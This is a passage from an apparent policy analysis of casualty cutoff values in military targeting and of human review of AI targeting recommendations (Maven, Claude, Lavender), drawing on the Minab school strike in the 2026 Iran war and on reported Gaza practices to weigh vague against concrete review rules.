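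By this account, the limit on noncombatant casualties began as a way to permit strikes at least as much as to prevent them. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the military later called such limits noncombatant casualty cutoff values.

The Pentagon built a much more detailed procedure around the number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) has analysts work through up to five levels. At each level they draw the area around the target in which the weapon could harm people or buildings. They stop if nothing civilian lies inside. Otherwise they move to the next level, which adds restrictions, such as a fixed direction of attack or a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. If they run out of ways to avoid harm, they reach level five and estimate the casualties.

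Here is a simplified version of that estimate with invented numbers. An apartment building has 6,000 square feet inside the danger area. A table for the region gives 1.5 people per 1,000 square feet at night, or nine people in total. If the strike would kill or injure half of them, the estimate is 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to five. If the cutoff is five or fewer, the commander on the spot may approve the strike. If the table had given two people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate would be six, and the decision would go to a higher headquarters. Some decisions could go as high as the defense secretary or the president.

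An inspector could check many parts of this procedure. Commands had to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the area showed no sign of change. Only trained and certified analysts could make the estimates, and a central database recorded their test scores. The US military had a rule on the age of imagery years before anyone proposed one for AI recommendations.

The drafters did not intend the number to replace judgment. They wrote that the method is "not an exact science" and that nobody should present its output as an expected casualty count. The method left out people walking or driving past. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) still required commanders to use it as one part of evaluating proportionality. A strike below the cutoff could therefore be unlawful if the target was not worth the expected deaths.

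### Why the Pentagon dropped the cutoff

For much of the Obama administration, the civilian casualty cutoff for most targets was zero. The Pentagon loosened this limit in the war against Islamic State. *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) described a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. The Pentagon had also let the commander of the war approve some strikes that previously needed Central Command's permission, because waiting for permission could mean losing the target.

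Requiring a higher officer's approval did not guarantee a second review of the strike. Gersten, who later helped run the air campaign, said he sometimes woke the head of Central Command at night to ask for a cutoff of about 15, and the general told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten at least had to explain the strike to someone. But if the senior officer always agrees, the requirement only adds a delay and a record.

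The Pentagon stopped using the cutoffs in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it "did not find them to be either effective or useful", but gave no measurements. He also said that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagreed, pointing to differences between predicted and actual harm.

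Critics disagreed about the cutoffs. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero was far stricter than the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, wanted to keep the numbers and said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the cutoff was lower. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought that without such a number, commanders might never discuss how much harm was acceptable.

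The most damaging criticism came from Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, who said that nobody reliably compared estimated deaths with actual deaths. He had used old census figures when choosing targets in Iraq in 2003. If the estimates are wrong, an exact cutoff doesn't reliably limit how many people are killed.

In March 2017, an air strike on two snipers in a Mosul building also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside and would have refused if he had. Without that knowledge, no cutoff for expected civilian deaths, whether one or 30, could have prevented the strike.

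The Pentagon still lacked a good standard after it dropped the number. Myers (2023), in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*, reported that reviews begun in 2021 found the Pentagon had no codified policies on preventing civilian harm or handling its aftermath. In December 2023 it issued a 52-page instruction covering both. By then it had relied on judgment, then a number, then judgment again, without collecting the evidence needed to tell which protected civilians best.

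The army could repeat that mistake with AI recommendations. A tool that estimates civilian presence produces a number for every target, and the army could easily attach an approval threshold to that number. To avoid this mistake, it would have to compare a sample of estimates with what investigators found after the strikes, and change the threshold or withdraw the tool if the two did not match.

### The allowances reported in Gaza

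Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza raises the possibility that a numerical limit can permit more harm than a standard would. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation reported that immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers could now attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside. The military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day. From November it tightened the rules, including by halving the allowance for low-level targets.

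The Israeli magazine +972 had earlier reported a similar figure. According to Dawn, two of the magazine's sources said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, an AI-based targeting system. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

Israel disputes much of this. Responding to the Guardian about the +972 report, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said its procedures require it to assess military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not do so "categorically". It said Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and that the IDF does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. The IDF acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently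 used lawful means.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an individual assessment for every strike and also limit how much harm an officer of a certain rank may approve. The American cutoff was supposed to work this way. The dispute is over what officers did below the limit. If they still asked whether the target was worth the expected deaths, the figure of 20 only determined who made the decision. If they treated anything up to 20 as already approved, the figure replaced the proportionality test. The written procedures that the IDF describes don't show which of these happened, and anonymous interviews are imperfect evidence.

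A limit per strike also does little to control the total number of civilians put at risk. Under a limit of 20 civilians per strike, fifty strikes a day could endanger 1,000 people, and under the halved limit they could still endanger 500. The daily limit that the military reportedly removed would have stopped this. Daily limits matter more when software can propose targets faster than staff could find them.

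The estimates were also reportedly unreliable. The Times found that the military often relied on a crude statistical model based mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching each building for long. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If an estimate was too low, an allowance of 20 could permit a strike on a building that held 50 people.

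No one can know whether Israeli officers would have shown more restraint without a number. Under a standard that prohibited only "excessive" deaths, some might have refused to bomb a family home to kill one junior fighter, and others might have accepted more than 20 deaths. The number would have made their decisions more alike, at a level their superiors chose. It also gave outsiders a definite limit to criticise, which the word "excessive" does not, and the army could halve it with one order.

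A command writing rules for AI recommendations should therefore consider whether each rule forbids approval or grants it. The rule "Do not approve unless you have found the vehicle in the original image" can only add to the checking an officer would do anyway. "You may approve any label with a confidence score above 95%" works like a casualty allowance, because it encourages officers to stop thinking once the score is high enough.

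## Evidence from decision-support systems in use

American forces struck about 2,000 targets with the help of AI in four days of the 2026 war with Iran. No public policy specified how much checking an AI recommendation needed. Officials, journalists and investigators have described parts of what happened, but most of the records that would show how carefully people checked the recommendations are still secret.

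### Maven and language models in the Iran war

The US military used AI more in this war than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's May 2026 CNN article, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that every regional command was already using Maven by March.

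Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work in Iran at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. These steps make up most of the chain in the missile launcher example. Stanley was speaking at the manufacturer's event, so he had little reason to dwell on mistakes.

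Accounts of the language models' role differ. Lyngaas's sources said that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a German technology site, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

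These may be three descriptions of the same output, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer puts it forward. But which description is accurate affects who is responsible for what. If the model only pointed to a building, an officer had to work out what it was, whereas the officer may only have confirmed a building that the model nominated as a target. The military's logs might show which happened, but it has not released them.

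The figures for the pace of strikes come from better sources. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed the declaration's authenticity in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command until 2025, said the system he helped build there could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran.

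Stanley's figure works out to one target every three minutes, and Kurilla's to one every 86 seconds. Neither is the time anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once and staffs had prepared some of the lists before the war. An evaluator would need to know how many reviewers were on duty and how long each took, and the military has not published either number.

AI may also have improved some of the checking. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that processes all of it could find evidence that a building is civilian as well as evidence that it is military. But Kurilla said data analytics and AI had let the military dramatically increase how many strikes it could conduct, so commanders seem to have used at least some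 of the saved time on more targets.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Nothing on the public record contradicts his claim that humans make the decisions, but the statement does not cover what they looked at before deciding.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. A July letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cited reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children.

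The United States has not formally accepted responsibility or published its investigation. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting.

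The evidence that outdated data caused the strike is strong. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that, according to two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated information. Sources gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, and Just Security traces the error to how the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the site.

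These reports probably all depend on the same unpublished inquiry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the satellite images are independent of the inquiry, and so are the school's website and social media accounts, which Reuters found. All of these sources show that the site had changed years before the strike.

According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an American analyst recorded the changes at the site years before the war, in a system that did not communicate with the one used for targeting. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) dates the analyst's concern to 2019. American intelligence therefore had the correct information for about seven years, but the people compiling target lists were unlikely to find it.

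The most serious allegation came in July, when CNN reported that senior officers had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes including the one on the school. Two of its sources said the reason was "expediency". Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of the report, adds that the automated warnings called for the intelligence to be revalidated. CNN's report relies on three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not released the warnings.

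### What AI contributed to the mistake

Early accounts of the school strike in Iran mostly cleared AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human mistake. Semafor's sources held the view stated in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. According to an analysis cited in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

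In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the internal investigation of the strike on an Iranian school listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery, poor intelligence and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026, in Chinese) agree on this in their summaries of the investigation. The first is from a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings it describes.

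Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. EconoTimes attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but notes that the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved.

The early and late accounts can both be right. Maven may have worked as designed when it passed on a false database entry, while officers relied on it for a check it did not perform. In the experiments on automation bias, people accepted wrong answers from the machine. At Minab, some staff may instead have taken the lack of a Maven warning as a sign that the data were good. A policy could prevent that misunderstanding by requiring every tool to list the checks it does not make.

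The staff cuts could explain much of the failure even if AI played no part. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. The summary also attributes the pressure on reviewers partly to the pace of the campaign, which Maven made possible by reducing hours of work on target lists to minutes. So Maven may have helped create the conditions for an error even if it made none itself.

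In every account, a person approved the strike. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army information officer, writes, without giving a source, that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. The military experts Semafor cites could not tell whether anyone had asked to compare recent images with older ones. Without that comparison, Semafor explains, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. People may therefore have checked the target without discovering that it was not.

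People could disagree about whether that check was "appropriate." Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. An officer could argue that some haste was reasonable on the opening day of a war, but that would be much harder if the officer had seen a warning that the data needed revalidating. This part of the case supports defenders of the open standard, because an investigator could enforce even a vague duty against someone who ignored a specific warning.

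There is little public evidence that anyone has tried. CNN reported in July that the military had not ordered the standard, more thorough intelligence review of the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data were at fault, had taken part only in an initial, more superficial review.

### Which rule would have applied

The law of war already required the commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. But the Pentagon could dispute what was feasible for one building among a thousand.

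The Pentagon's 2009 method for estimating civilian harm was more specific because it limited how old imagery could be. No public information shows whether a similar limit was in force in February 2026 or whether anyone applied it to this site. The limit might not have helped, because the method estimates harm around a target already identified as military. Analysts could have used a recent image to measure the distance to nearby houses without checking what the target building was.

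The imagery seems to have been recent enough to show the school. The Decoder says it was about seven years old, which would date it to around 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The database entry that called the place a military facility was out of date. A limit on the time since someone last confirmed what the building was for would therefore be more useful than a limit on the age of the imagery.

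| Possible rule | Likely effect at Minab | Whether existing procedure required it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagery no more than 90 days old | Helpful only if someone also asked what the building was | The 2009 method did, for estimates of civilian harm; the position in 2026 is not public |
| No approval unless someone has confirmed the building's use within the past year | Would have stopped the strike until someone looked again | Warnings reportedly called for revalidation, but commanders could go ahead |
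| A check of the current no-strike list | None, if the school was missing from the list | Armies keep such lists; whether this school was on one is not public |
| A search of public sources, separate from the target database | Would probably have found the school's website | Only through the general duty to take feasible precautions |
| Review by a civilian-harm specialist | Might have caught the error | No such review reportedly took place |

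If CNN's sources are right, the military in the second row's case already had something close to a concrete rule, and the system applied it correctly by warning that the data were stale. The rule failed because commanders could bypass the warnings. A default rule would have required a named commander to record a reason for each target approved on stale data, and "expediency" would have been a weak reason to record. No public account describes what commanders had to record when they bypassed the warnings.

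Minab therefore supports the narrow claim that a requirement needs consequences for people who skip it. It counts against the critics' simplest claim, that the main problem is the lack of specific requirements.

An extra check would have taken a manageable amount of time. A ten-minute search of public sources for each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. Senator Kaine's letter refers to preselected lists of targets, so analysts could have done much of this work before the war began. The school was a fixed building, so the argument for letting commanders act quickly was much weaker than it is for a mobile launcher.

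A rule could have held only the strikes on fixed sites with stale entries and let the rest go ahead. A planner could object that the order for a large opening assault came late, and that delaying hundreds of strikes would have given Iran time to fire back. The strength of that objection depends on how many entries were stale. If nearly all of them were, the warning would also have done little to help commanders tell which targets were dangerous, and they might have learned to ignore it.

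### Changes after the strike

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before authorising strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's summary. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more information from public sources.

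This is evidence that a command can revise its procedures within months, during a war and without waiting for Congress. The new text is not public, so nobody outside the military can tell whether it sets a maximum age for target data or only calls for more care.

The software changes could help if officers act on the new flags. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale data now have more reason to, so they may check less themselves. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If commanders approved targets in February despite warnings, more warnings will change little unless bypassing them becomes harder.

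Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, as revised in April, envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces should normally operate, and commanders use judgment in applying it, so the revision does not by itself authorise any system to act. But it describes a different human role from the one in Hegseth's statement. If officers only monitor, an action goes ahead unless they notice a problem and stop it, whereas if they must approve each recommendation, nothing happens to a target that a busy officer never reaches.

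The phrase "human monitoring" could cover AI actions that call for very different amounts of attention. If AI sends a drone back for another look at a vehicle, a mistake wastes some fuel. If it adds the vehicle to a strike list, it changes what the commander sees. If it fires, it is an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 applies.

The Air Force reissued its targeting publication on 1 May to follow the revised joint doctrine. The summary in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions and new requirements on preventing and responding to civilian harm, but does not mention AI in targeting. Carrying out the new requirements would take staff, and Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%.

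### The September hearing and the October audit

At its 16 September hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission considered the concern that people may not be able to verify targets fast enough. The commission, a bipartisan body of House members, investigates human rights but cannot pass legislation. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

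The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. They offered informed arguments about a risk, not measurements of how fast targeting staffs work.

A committee with access to classified records could get much closer to an answer by finding out how many people reviewed targets on 28 February, how many targets carried a warning about stale data, and how many of those targets the reviewers rejected. If they rejected almost none, the human review probably had little effect.

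In October, GAO reported on the Pentagon's wider system for overseeing AI. The department's AI office writes the guidance on responsible use, but the military services and agencies carry it out. GAO recommended that the office define roles and responsibilities in the forum where the office, services and agencies are meant to settle problems together, and specify how often the forum should meet. GAO also found that the office faced workforce challenges. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

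Under this arrangement, two commands can apply the same principle differently, and it may be unclear whose job it is to notice. That fits the officials' admission that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely. But GAO audited management, not strikes, so its findings do not show that clearer roles would have saved the school.

### Twenty-second reviews in Gaza

The most detailed public account of people reviewing AI-generated targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. For suspected junior militants, the main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men.

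The magazine also reported that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. It has not published the full directives, the sample, or any record of how long reviews took. The officers were anonymous, and their experience may not have been typical.

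As with the reported casualty allowances, the two accounts partly concern different things, because the military describes what its procedures required and the officers describe what they did. If the written procedures required officers to examine each target independently but didn't specify what that involved, an officer under pressure could treat 20 seconds as enough.

The officers' account also weakens the case for concrete rules in one respect. The rule "Confirm that the target is a man" takes seconds to teach, and an inspector can verify compliance from a recording, but it is nearly useless for telling a fighter from a civilian man. If Lavender marked 1,000 people, and 95 men and five women among them were not militants, reviewers who followed the rule perfectly would still approve all 95 men. A rule that required reviewers to find a second, independent sign of membership would have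 taken longer but caught more of these errors.

In the Israeli experiment described earlier, military personnel distrusted a replica targeting system. This seems to conflict with the officers' accounts but does not refute them, because the participants were not working through dozens of names a day in the weeks after a massacre. The experiment suggests that routine and pressure may explain quick approvals better than a natural trust in machines.

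### No comparison under concrete rules

These cases show that people can make the final decision and still miss a serious error. They cannot show how often that happens, or whether a concrete rule would make it less common, because no comparable staff worked under such a rule.

The public does not know how many of the 2,000 targets in the first days of the Iran war were mistakes. Five mistakes would be an error rate of 0.25%, and 50 would be 2.5%. Either rate would mean little without the rate for a similar campaign planned without AI, or with AI under stricter rules. The Pentagon did not collect reliable figures of this kind in earlier wars.

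Reporters are also much more likely to hear about some errors than others. A strike on a full school leaves witnesses, photographs and grieving families. If software mislabels an empty warehouse and a missile destroys it, people outside the military may never find out. Successful checks are just as hard to see. If an analyst had removed another school from the target list the day before, reporters would probably not have heard about it.

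Central Command's new procedures allow only a poor before-and-after comparison, because the software, the sources and the review process all changed together. The opening days of a war are also unusually busy, so mistakes might have become rarer even without the new procedures. New York's firearms order raised the same difficulty.

The Pentagon already has the material to run a version of the missing experiment comparing vague and concrete instructions. It could give two groups of analysts who had not worked on the war the target list from 28 February and only the information available that morning. One group would be told to use appropriate judgment. The other could approve a building only after confirming its current use from a source outside the target database. The researchers would have to leave out Minab because the analysts would probably recognise it. They could then compare each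 group's decisions on the other sites with what investigators have since learned about those sites.
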